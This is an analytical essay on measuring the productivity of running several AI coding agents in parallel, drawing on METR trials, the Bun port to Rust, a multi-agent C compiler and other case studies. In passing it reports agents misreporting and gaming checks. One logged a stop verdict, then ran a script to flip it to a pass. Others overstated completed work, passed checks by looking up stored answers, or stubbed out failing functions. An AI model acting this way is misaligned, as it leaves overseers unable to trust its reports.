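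Some of these messages may not come from a person. METR found that when an agent starts other agents, its instructions to them can look just like messages a person typed. However, a check of 100 messages from its most advanced user found no obvious mistakes. Abdo and Brom counted their own messages only after removing tool notifications, typed shortcuts for commands, messages from other agent sessions, interruption markers and automatic summaries. Alzahrani describes a rule for removing duplicates but no such filter, and his system ran scheduled jobs.

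His logs contain 18,596 tool results but only 2,385 tool calls, even though a result normally follows a call. The logs presumably recorded calls and results in different ways, so the ratio of the two doesn't measure how often the tools worked.

### Active hours

Alzahrani estimates active time with a capped-gap rule. He sorts the logged events by time, measures the gap between each event and the next, shortens every gap longer than 30 minutes to 30 minutes, and adds up all the gaps. The idea is that work probably continued through a short gap but stopped at some point during a long one.

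Suppose a log has events at 9:00, 9:10, 10:30 and 10:35. The gaps are 10, 80 and 5 minutes. Capping each gap at 30 minutes gives an active time of 10 + 30 + 5 = 45 minutes. Raising the cap to 60 minutes gives 10 + 60 + 5 = 75 minutes from the same log.

Alzahrani's whole log comes to 579.7 hours with gaps capped at 30 minutes and 674.1 hours with gaps capped at 60. Raising the cap adds at most half an hour per gap, so the 94.4-hour difference means at least 189 gaps were longer than 30 minutes. Each of those gaps counts as half an hour in the lower estimate, so together they make up at least 94 hours of it, about a sixth, and the log doesn't record what he was doing during them. Some were probably nights. If there was a gap of at least half an hour between each active day and the next, those 95 gaps alone added 47.5 hours to the lower estimate.

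Alzahrani warns that both totals are estimates of system activity, "not direct human labor hours". They could overstate or understate the time he spent working. A scheduled job that logged an event every half hour would produce 24 active hours a day, including the hours he slept. Three hours spent reading a draft without touching the system would count as 30 minutes under the rule.

METR's transcript analysis uses a measure closer to the operator's time. It counts the 10-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several sessions were in use. If all four events in the example were typed messages and the windows started on the hour, the total would be 30 minutes. If the operator typed only at 9:00 and 10:30, it would be 20 minutes. The measure still misses time the operator spends reading without typing, which can be a large part of supervision.

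Self-reported hours are hard to interpret when one person runs several agents at once. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) had developers record how long they spent on each task, with or without AI. Some found this difficult when using agents because they did unrelated work while waiting for the agents to finish. METR judged the times unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. An operator who spends an hour on three parallel tasks could reasonably record a full hour for each, 20 minutes for each, or only the minutes she spent looking at each one.

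Calendar time is an even less reliable guide to effort. Three of the chip-design research projects that Zhu and colleagues describe ran for 23, 32 and 54 days, but the supervising author later estimated spending only a few active hours a week on the work.

### Finished and abandoned work

Alzahrani's closest measure of finished work is a count of 482 "output-proxy events", which are dated entries in the memory files that record something as completed or delivered. He found them with rules based on words such as "drafted", "fixed", "deployed" and "sent". A manuscript revision and a LinkedIn draft can each count as one event. People and agents both wrote the memory files, so an agent that was quicker to declare success would raise the total. Abdo and Brom point out that agents tend to overstate what they have completed.

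The number of files would be a worse measure. Alzahrani's teaching folder held 1,488 files and his manuscript folder 39, but the teaching total may include images and other files that software generated automatically. He had not yet worked out how many separate pieces of work the files represented.

He also acknowledges that he did not systematically count abandoned or failed work, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 482 events. An operator who finished 482 of 500 pieces of work would have a success rate of 96%, and one who finished 482 of 2,000 would have a rate of 24%, but both would have the same count of finished work. METR's transcript analysis treats failure more sensibly, because it gives no credit for failed work but still counts the time the person spent on it.

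Abdo and Brom report that agents finished 288 of 581 planned tasks. The tasks came from nine pieces of work in seven projects, including scientific software and two book revisions, all of which Abdo and Brom had run themselves with Claude Code. They could give a total because the tasks were written down in advance. In their workflow, agents write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and a person must approve each stage before the next begins.

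But the completion rate, 288 of 581 tasks (50%), isn't a success rate either. Five of the nine pieces of work were complete, with 148 tasks between them. In the other four, 140 of 433 tasks were done when the study ended, and two of the four were still under way. One book revision accounted for 181 of the unfinished tasks. A later cutoff could have given a much higher percentage without any change in how well the agents worked.

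### Errors found

Case studies also count the problems that the operator or a reviewing agent found, usually as evidence of careful oversight. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, a reviewer agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects. It produced 111 reports containing 508 findings, 75 of which were "blocking", the most serious category. Abdo and Brom did not check whether the findings were real defects, so nobody knows how many were, or how many defects the reviewer missed.

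The reviewer found nothing wrong in only five of its 111 reports, although it had been told to expect that result most of the time. Either the documents were much worse than the designers expected, or the reviewer tends to find something whenever an agent asks it to look. The second explanation is quite plausible. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) assessed what share of automated code reviewers' comments on 98 closed pull requests was useful, and 12 of the 13 reviewers averaged below 60%.

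More reviewing also produces more findings. In three of the projects, the reviewer used about half of its tokens on repeat reviews that followed a report with no blocking finding. Six of those 30 repeats produced a blocking finding, but the documents had changed in the meantime, so Abdo and Brom couldn't tell whether the reviewer had missed those problems the first time.

Claude Code also did most of the analysis, under the authors' direction, on logs it had written. There was no second human coder. Scripts produced most of the totals, which guards against miscounting. But a script can't correct a misleading log entry, and a model of the same kind might accept the entry for the same reasons that another instance wrote it. Separate agent sessions reviewed the manuscript and did find claims that the data didn't support.

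Some of the entries were misleading. After each block of tasks, the agent in charge compared the project's files with an earlier inventory and recorded whether a task had declared every change. It flagged 11 of 247 checks. A full reading of the log found other undeclared changes that the agent had recorded as "yes", meaning that everything was in order. Once, it logged that work should stop, then seconds later ran a script to change that verdict to a pass. The original verdict survived only because the script edited the wrong row. The figure of 11 is the agent's own account of its behavior, and the true number of checks with undeclared changes was higher.

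Alzahrani's 889 events are even harder to interpret. The total goes up when an agent breaks something, when someone fixes it, when a test passes, and when he adds a new rule, so a higher total could mean worse work or better checking. In his appendix, Alzahrani says the total "should not be used as a rate until classified", yet his main text gives it as 9.26 per active day. His definition of an output event also includes verification, so one successful test could be counted in both the 889 and the 482.

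Even a long record of passed tests may not show that a tool does what it was built to do. Zhu and colleagues describe an early tool for optimizing programmable chips that passed hundreds of checks by looking up stored solutions. The checks confirmed that the circuits it returned worked, but didn't test whether it could optimize a new circuit. The researchers discovered the problem only when they tried inputs that weren't in the store.

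### Interventions

An intervention is any time the operator redirects, corrects or stops an agent. Operators often cite a low count as evidence that their agents need little supervision. Suppose three operators each log two interventions in a day. The first operator's agents made two mistakes, and she corrected both. The second operator's agents made twenty, but she noticed and corrected only two. The third operator's agents also made twenty, and she caught them all, but she fixed eighteen in her own editor, where the agents' log didn't record them. A low count can therefore result from reliable agents, an inattentive operator or an incomplete log.

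The second and third problems both occurred in the gated workflow. In one book project, an agent noted during four tasks that a chapter's text never mentioned two of its figures. The agent in charge copied each note into the log, but nobody acted until the authors noticed the problem while reading the chapter. In the same project, the authors edited a chapter online while an agent was working on it, and the file check didn't detect the edits.

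The count also depends on what the researcher calls an intervention. According to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study found that experienced users approved fewer individual actions than new users but interrupted their agents more often. The Decoder's report on the same study describes the rise in interruptions as modest. If researchers count approvals as interventions, the total could fall as users gain experience, whereas a count of interruptions alone would rise for the same users.

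Interventions also differ in what they contribute. Zhu and colleagues sometimes suggested a technical idea and sometimes rejected an answer to an easier question than the one they had asked. In four of 16 selected interventions on one project, they only cut back reviews and other procedures that were hindering the research. Treating all 16 as human contributions to the algorithm would overstate how much of it people designed. Readers could tell these cases apart if operators recorded why they intervened each time.

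## What is missing without a control group

Suppose an operator runs several agents for four weeks and merges 60 changes, all of them useful, and that her log is perfect, so the usual problems with counts don't arise. To learn what concurrency added, she has to subtract the number of changes she would have merged in the same four weeks with one agent. She can't observe this number, called the counterfactual, because she lives through those weeks only once. Running several agents tripled her output if she would have merged 20 changes with one, but raised it by only 20% if she would have merged 50, and her log would be the same in both cases.

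She also has to compare with the right alternative. Working with no AI, with one agent and with several agents are three different ways of working, and people easily mistake the gain over the first for the gain over the second. Suppose she would have merged 10 changes without AI:

| Changes merged in four weeks | If concurrency helps a lot | If it helps a little |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 |
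| One agent | 20 | 50 |
| Several agents (the only row she observes) | 60 | 60 |
| Gain from using AI at all | 6-fold | 6-fold |
| Gain from concurrency | 3-fold | 1.2-fold |

In both columns, she can truthfully say that agents multiplied her output by six. That figure helps someone decide whether to use AI at all, but someone who already runs one agent and is considering a second needs the last row.

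METR's transcript analysis shows how hard the last row is to fill in. The staff's tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, by a language model's estimates. Time savings tended to be higher on days when people ran more agents at once, and the person with the highest concurrency also had the highest savings. METR suspects that concurrency contributed but says the data can't establish it. Small, independent tasks suit both parallel agents and AI in general, so a day full of them could raise both concurrency and estimated savings even if concurrency saved no time. The extra work may also be worth less, since about half the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member was for work that person wouldn't have done without AI.

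### Comparing operators with their own past

Without a control group, the easiest comparison is with the operator's own earlier output. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), Oskar Groth, who makes Mac apps and is the only person at his company, describes a large increase. He began using lead agents, which he calls orchestrators, in September 2026. In the two weeks from the end of that month, his agents made 2,028 commits to one of his apps, Backdrop, more than it had received in the previous five years.

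Groth also published the weekly counts, so readers can see when the rise happened:

| Weeks in 2026 | How he worked | Backdrop commits per week |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 to September 6 | Several agents, which he coordinated himself | 10 on average |
| September 7 to 27 | An orchestrator in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (from September 9) | 80 on average |
| September 28 to October 4 | Moving the orchestrator to Claude Code | 225 |
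| October 5 to 11 | An orchestrator in Claude Code | 1,516 |

His chart labels the first period "One thread at a time", but he writes that on a normal day he already had several threads going. The comparison is therefore between coordinating several agents himself and having another agent coordinate them. It doesn't include a period with only one agent.

The largest jump, about 19-fold, came when Groth switched to Claude Opus 5.5, after the orchestrator was already in place. He writes, "The setup was the same; the model made the difference." Concurrency may still have contributed, because a better orchestrator may be able to keep more agents busy. But Groth doesn't report how many agents were working at once before and after the switch, so nobody can separate the effect of the new model from the effect of concurrency.

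His commit habits also changed. Earlier in the year he often worked on something for a day or more before committing, whereas his agents now make about four commits for each pull request they merge. They merge 239 pull requests a week, while he used to make about ten commits a week. If his output had not risen at all, each old commit would have to contain as much work as 23 of the new pull requests. That seems too many, so the new habit probably explains only part of the rise, though it could easily be a large part.

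Groth's case involves a newer model and a changed commit habit. Output can also rise after someone adopts a new way of working because they get better at it, and they may work longer hours out of excitement or choose easier tasks that suit it. None of these effects has to be large, because they multiply. If a newer model and smaller commits each raise the commit count by 30%, easier tasks raise it by 25%, and practice and longer hours each raise it by 20%, the count triples even if running several agents at once contributes nothing. Hua removed most of these causes from the backend comparison by giving both backends the same model and tasks, but none of the operators who report a rise in output compared one agent with several in this way.

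### Comparing one operator with a planned team

Some authors compare the operator with the team that would otherwise have done the work. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. The bank had planned for four engineers to build a digital signature platform in six three-week sprints. One engineer, who is also one of the paper's authors, built it with AI agents in three sprints.

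The engineer gave agents four roles: working out requirements, writing specifications, developing the core business logic, and developing routine parts such as infrastructure. The finished platform had five features, divided into 25 smaller pieces called user stories, and went into production in October 2025. All 113 integration tests passed, though the bank's systems would have blocked the release if any had failed. Human testers found one accessibility defect, and no defects turned up after release. The code is private, but the bank's managers saw the same figures in their ordinary reports. These results are decent evidence that one person did the job.

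The halved schedule is much weaker evidence, because Vilas Boas and colleagues don't explain how the bank arrived at six sprints. They also report that the same team had historically delivered four or five features every four sprints. At that rate, five features would take four to five sprints, so the engineer's three sprints cut the schedule by 25% to 40%, not 50%.

The plan also determines the reported 88% fall in staff costs, from R$492,000 to R$60,000, so this figure mostly repeats the first finding. At equal pay, four people working for six sprints cost eight times as much as one person working for three, so the planned staffing alone produces a saving of 87.5%.

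Vilas Boas and colleagues also compare effort per Business Complexity Point, a bank measure that an AI system assigns to each user story from its description. This should be a better comparison, because it doesn't depend on the plan. They report that effort fell from 8.93 hours per point to 2.2 and call this a 51% reduction, but it is a 75% reduction. Elsewhere in the paper, 2.20 is the number of points per *hour*. At that rate, the project's 890 points took about 405 hours, or 45 hours a week for nine weeks. At 2.2 hours per point, they would have taken 218 hours a week, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Unless the hours-per-point figure includes other people's time, it is probably a units error.

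The figures for each sprint imply almost exactly 135 hours of work. That looks more like a standard allotment than a record of the engineer's time, and if it is, the data would leave out any overtime. The paper acknowledges that user stories about the interface tend to score more points than other stories that take similar effort, and that the project had more of them in its later sprints. Part of the 5.4-fold rise in points per hour between the first sprint and the third therefore comes from a change in the kind of work.

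Even a perfect estimate of the team's speed would leave the effect of running several agents at once unknown. The engineer supervised one agent on the core logic while another built routine parts by itself. But Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the time saved to avoiding meetings and handoffs between specialists, which an engineer working alone would also have avoided with one agent or no AI at all. The study also compares a team's average with the work of one senior engineer who had spent four years with the bank's systems. Vilas Boas and colleagues propose comparing squads of one, two and three people who all use AI. That would be a real improvement, but isolating the effect of using several agents would also require varying the number of agents per person.

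### What controlled trials found

A randomized trial can estimate what the result would have been if the work had been done the other way, because chance decides how each task is done. Each task is still done only one way, but over many tasks the other differences between the two groups tend to even out.

METR ran a randomized controlled trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting a task into several pieces couldn't make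 AI look more productive.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the study, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. A job that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken them about 119 minutes with it, and they would have believed it took about 80.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well produce a speedup. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is harder to dismiss, since newer models don't obviously make people better at judging their own speed.

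METR's follow-up, begun in August 2025, included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

METR doesn't trust these estimates much, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If a trial is missing tasks that AI speeds up tenfold, its average speedup will be too low. METR therefore thinks the true speedup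 was probably larger than its estimate, but says the data are only weak evidence of how much larger.

Published case studies probably overstate the gains, because people seldom write up failures. If a controlled trial finds a small gain and a case study reports a huge one, this selection probably explains some of the difference, so the true gain isn't necessarily midway between them.

Both trials compared AI with no AI, and their design is poorly suited to measuring work on several tasks at once. A developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) used to do one thing at a time and now does two or three while waiting for AI. Suppose two tasks would each take her an hour by hand. With an agent, each takes 70 minutes from start to finish but needs only 20 minutes of her attention. If she does them one after the other and counts the waiting, AI slows her down by 17%. If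 she runs them together, she might finish both in 80 minutes instead of two hours. METR acknowledges in its transcript analysis that having developers do issues one at a time may understate how much AI can help them, and suggests letting participants in future studies work on several at once.

Letting developers run several agents at once in a trial that randomizes individual tasks creates another problem, beyond the unreliable time records METR found among developers who used several agents. If an agent is working in the background while the developer does a no-AI task, the agent's questions interrupt her and slow that task down. The two tasks are no longer independent, so comparing their times doesn't isolate the effect of AI. A researcher would do better to randomize whole periods of work, such as a developer's days.

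### How far to trust operators' own estimates

Without a trial, many authors ask the operator how much faster the work went. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, the median respondent reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that are now quick but were never very important. METR's example is a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long and doesn't matter much to the project.

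The respondents weren't a random sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The larger problem is that people may not be able to answer such questions at all. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

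Someone who reports a threefold speedup is claiming that a 100-minute job now takes 33 minutes. If her estimate of the time saved were 39 percentage points too high, as the developers' was in that trial, the job would take 72 minutes, a 1.4-fold speedup. The 39-point error isn't a reliable correction for other reports, because it comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools. METR knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

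Estimating the gain from concurrency is probably harder still. An operator who has run six agents every day for months has to imagine how much she would get done with a single agent running a current model, when she last worked that way with an older model. Her answer may help explain why she works as she does, but it is poor evidence for a particular productivity multiplier.

### When an effect is too large to need a trial

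People accept some effects without a control group, and they are often right to. Doctors didn't need a randomized trial to learn that ether works as an anesthetic. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) tries to say when this is reasonable.

One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother blocked the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of ten seconds. Glasziou and colleagues count the zero removals in those periods as half a removal, to avoid dividing by zero, and compare the two rates:

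(1 / 1) ÷ (0.5 / 720) = 1,440

Glasziou and colleagues suggest that when the rate ratio is above 10 and chance is a very unlikely explanation (a probability below 0.01), the treatment probably had a real effect. Other causes can easily double a rate, but they usually have to be implausibly strong to multiply it by ten. Glasziou and colleagues admit that the threshold is a matter of judgment, and they stress that the argument works best when the condition is stable, because the outcome without treatment is then predictable. A single success is much less convincing for conditions that come and go, such as asthma.

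Groth's numbers pass the threshold easily. He made 1,516 commits in a week, about 150 times his earlier average and more than ten times the 144 he made in his busiest earlier week. However, a commit can be any size, so counting commits is less clear-cut than checking whether a bead is still in a nostril. A large ratio makes it unlikely that something else caused a real change, but it doesn't rule out a change in how much work each commit represents.

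A treatment that obviously works may still be no better than another treatment. Glasziou and colleagues describe an operation for heartburn after which the share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95% to 5%. They think the operation clearly works, but would still want randomized trials to compare it with drugs or other operations. Similarly, an operator may obviously do better with several agents than with no AI, but that doesn't show whether several agents are better than one.

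Even without an estimate of the effect's size, an uncontrolled case can refute a claim that something is impossible. It can also be used to trace a mechanism, because a detailed record may show how one event led to another even when nobody can say how often this happens.

### The port of Bun

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun is probably the best candidate for a dramatic effect in software. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Sumner created it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and Bun's users kept running into crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used agents to translate Bun into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such bugs.

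The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then had it write up the results as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 agents running at the peak. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. Once the code compiled, further workflows repaired it until Bun's entire test suite passed on all six platforms. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

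Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used one of the company's models before its release, so outside confirmation is valuable. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the version number of the unreleased Bun and the names of 563 Rust source files. His findings leave little doubt that the port exists and that people use it.

Bun's port from Zig to Rust also has an unusually good baseline. The code would not have changed languages by itself, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to port it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes rewrites that were planned for nine months and took 18 months or more. At the pace Sumner estimates, one engineer without AI would have finished about 1% of the port in 11 days. Even if his estimate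 of the time needed were five times too high, that engineer would have finished only about 5%, so the effect would still be large.

The ratio depends on when the port counts as finished. Sumner compares an estimated year of work for three engineers with the 11 days until he merged the code, but he wasn't confident enough to release it then. Claude Code first shipped with it on June 17, 45 days after he started, which lowers the ratio in calendar time from 33 to 8. By July 8 the new Bun was available only as a preview, and the team had done 11 rounds of automated security review since the merge. It isn't clear how much of this later work Sumner's estimate includes. He also says he would never have attempted the rewrite without agents, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old bugs one at a time.

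All this is strong evidence that agents can do a very large, well-specified translation much faster than people can. The specification matters a great deal, and very few projects start with anything like Bun's. The old program defined what the new one should do, and its test suite contained more than a million checks that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in.

The evidence about concurrency is weaker, because Sumner didn't also do the port with one agent. If all 64 agents had worked without a break for the full 11 days and the work had divided perfectly, one agent would have needed 704 days. The true figure must be lower, since 64 was the peak and the agents sometimes stalled for minutes when the machine's disk froze. It still seems very unlikely that one agent would have finished in 11 days. Sumner did split the work into four parallel parts when he found the first attempt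 at full translation too slow. This is the closest his account comes to a direct test, but he doesn't report the speed before and after.

Sumner's account is better at showing how concurrency can go wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran a Git command that set aside uncommitted changes, another restored them, and a third reset the files. A single agent working alone would not have had this conflict. Sumner banned the commands and later gave each of the four groups its own copy of the code. Readers can see without a control group how this problem arose, and other operators whose agents share a folder can reasonably expect to encounter it.

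All 64 agents were also working on one program toward one goal. Sumner could correct many of them with a single instruction, as he did when they began substituting empty placeholders for functions that wouldn't compile. The port is therefore little help in judging how many separate projects a person can run.

Sumner supervised by reading the agents' output, looking for recurring problems and changing the workflows. Before merging, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and read much of the code himself next to the original. The tests and reviewing agents did most of the checking, and he doesn't report how many errors he caught or missed. By July, people had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and the team fixed them all. Nineteen regressions may be a very good result for a translation of this size, but without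 a similar port that one person supervised with fewer agents, there is no way to tell whether running 64 at once made him miss more.

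## How far a throughput figure carries over to other people and projects

Suppose an operator ran the missing comparison and found that she produced three times as much with six agents as with one. An engineer at another company would still want to know whether he could expect the same. This is a question of external validity, or how well a result holds for other people, projects and times.

Besides the number of agents, a throughput figure depends on how easily the work divides, how good the tests are, how skilled the operator is, how strictly someone reviews the changes, which model the agents use, and how much money and time are available. If any of these differs, the same number of agents can produce a very different figure.

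### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Extra agents can even become useless partway through a single project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes such a case in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. There was no lead agent. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a small text file. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished a session, a loop started a new one with an empty conversation.

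Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC, a long-established compiler, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. It also uses GCC for one step of building Linux for ordinary PCs.

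Dividing the lines by the agents and days gives about 450 lines per agent per day, but how much the extra agents helped changed greatly during the project. At first the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different one. Later each agent took a different small open-source program and tried to get it to compile. When they reached the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini writes that having 16 agents didn't help at this stage.

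The operator got the agents making progress again by using GCC as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay somewhere in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and the agents could narrow it down further. They could now divide the work by looking for different bugs in different files, although the operator and the number of agents had not changed.

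### When parallel helpers improve the result

Amdahl's law, a standard formula in parallel computing, gives the maximum speedup from dividing work. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *N* agents and the rest has to happen in order, the speedup is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*). With 16 agents, it is about 9 if 95% of the work can be divided, 4 if 80% can, and 1.9 if half can. Real speedups are lower because the formula leaves out the time agents spend merging their changes and repairing conflicts.

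Letting an agent start helper agents can make results worse on small tasks. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 tasks to three coding products, once with the agent able to start helpers and once without. On 100 tasks that each asked for a fix to one reported problem, Claude Code solved 83 without helpers and 59 with them. Moonshot AI's Kimi Code fell from 77 to 59, and Codex solved 71 either way.

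On 26 larger tasks, each of which asked for a whole software library, Codex completed 9 without helpers and 15 with them, while Kimi Code completed 15 without and 12 with. Chance could easily explain Kimi Code's drop of three, since there were so few tasks and only one run per setting. But an engineer who had only read a report about Codex might expect too much from another product.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) looked more closely at large tasks in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, comparing an agent working alone with a main agent that could start up to 20 helpers. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, ten from each difficulty level. In both benchmarks, an agent builds a whole program or library, which hidden tests then score. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification, and ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the program it has to rebuild,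 so it can compare its version with the original.

Lyu and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, adding helper agents raised the average share of hidden tests passed from 67.7% to 70.6% on NL2Repo and from 76.2% to 77.4% on ProgramBench. It also raised the cost 3.8-fold and 3.2-fold, respectively. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

Each combination of task, model and setup had only one to three runs, and two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. On 10 of the 30 tasks, helpers improved the score in one repetition of the comparison and lowered it in another. With one run per setup on each task, this variation alone would give the average gain a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so a gain of 1.2 points could easily be chance. A similar gain with two later models makes a small benefit more plausible. A case study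 usually describes one run of one project, and the same operator might get a noticeably different result by starting over.

The tests also affect how fast parallel work appears to be. On NL2Repo, the version with helpers passed 47.2% of tests after five minutes, against 16.9% for the single agent, because many of the tests check one module at a time. On ProgramBench, neither had passed any by that point. Its tests run the whole program, so they can't pass until an agent has written the file that connects the parts, and the main agent with helpers wrote that file later than the single agent did. An operator could therefore report a large early gain by counting finished modules, but no gain by counting working programs.

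Agents also need good tests to show whether their work is correct. Carlini put most of his effort into tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and warns that without a nearly perfect check, Claude will solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and he had to add stricter automatic checks. In one of Lyu and colleagues' longer runs, an agent building a compiler added an error check that wrongly rejected any text followed by a line break, so it rejected every program that imported another file. None of the 27 checks the agent then ran caught the mistake, because they all used one-line programs.

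### The operator, the reviewer and the budget

A skilled operator may gain less from extra agents, because she already gets more out of one. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 56.4% of the tests on average. Adding helper agents raised the score by 8.8 points and almost quadrupled the cost. When Lyu and colleagues instead told a single agent to explore the reference program thoroughly before writing anything, the score rose by 6.7 points and the cost by only half.

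The instruction's effect varied widely by task. Its median gain was only 1.3 points, against 4.9 for helpers, but on one task, rebuilding a database tool, it raised the score from 47% to 75%, close to the 77% that helpers reached. An operator who usually gives such instructions would therefore gain little from helpers on that task, while one who doesn't would gain a lot. Operators probably also differ in how many agents they can supervise, so two people who give equally good instructions might still get different figures.

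The time spent reviewing each change can affect throughput even when the agents' output stays the same. If an operator's agents finish 40 changes a week and she has five hours for review, she can merge 20 of them at 15 minutes each, or all 40 at five minutes each. The figure of 40 probably won't carry over to a project with stricter review rules.

Review practices differ widely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that across 224 organizations, human review was less common for AI-assisted pull requests than for others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific people, who are also the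 most likely subjects of a case study, may account for most of it.

Budget also matters, because parallel agents need more of it before they produce anything. After spending $3 per task on ProgramBench, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had a program that passed 67.6% of the tests on average. At the same spending, the version with helpers had passed none because it didn't yet have a working program. An operator with a small budget could therefore see parallel agents fail on tasks where an operator with a larger budget sees them do slightly better than a single agent.

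Time limits can have the same effect even when the work divides easily. Li and colleagues describe an agent rebuilding a command-line tool with many separate commands. The agent divided 22 commands among 20 helpers, which all started within 11 seconds. It then waited for every helper to finish because it assumed they had two hours, but the whole run was limited to 40 minutes. Time ran out before the agent could test the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

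### Why published gains are larger than typical ones

Even an accurate figure can mislead readers if only the most successful operators publish. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that running several agents multiplies each operator's output by some factor, and that these factors follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve. Let the median factor be 1, so the typical operator gains nothing, and let the standard deviation of the logarithms be 0.5. About two thirds of operators would then produce between 0.6 and 1.65 times as much as before. These numbers are made up for illustration.

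The best of 100 operators would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, and *e* raised to the power 0.5 × 2.5 is about 3.5. This operator could truthfully report producing 3.5 times as much, although half of the 100 had produced less than before. The best result also grows with the number of people who try:

| Operators who try | Typical gain | Roughly what the best one reports |
|---|---|---|
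| 10 | 1× | 2.2× |
| 100 | 1× | 3.5× |
| 1,000 | 1× | 5.1× |

Less extreme selection also matters. If only operators who at least doubled their output published case studies, about 8 in 100 would publish, and their average gain would be 2.6-fold. A reader who found eight independent reports in agreement could still be wrong about the typical operator.

The best operator may not be able to repeat the result either. If half the variance in these gains came from lasting differences between people and half from luck that month, the best operator's expected gain the following month would be about 1.9 instead of 3.5. A second case study of the same operator would be a useful check, provided she commits, before she knows the result, to publishing it.

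The people running the agents also choose their projects. Carlini chose the compiler to test what models could just barely do. Both the compiler and Bun's port to Rust had excellent tests and a reference program, which few ordinary business applications have.

### What larger samples show

Studies of whole companies or populations are less skewed by which operators get studied, because they include people with disappointing results. Three recent ones use very different methods and find mostly much smaller gains than the best-known cases.

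Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent, during one week in January 2026. They used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to predict what the adopters would have produced without the tools. Over the next 115 days, adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false starting date in October 2025, they found no clear effect, as expected if the method works.

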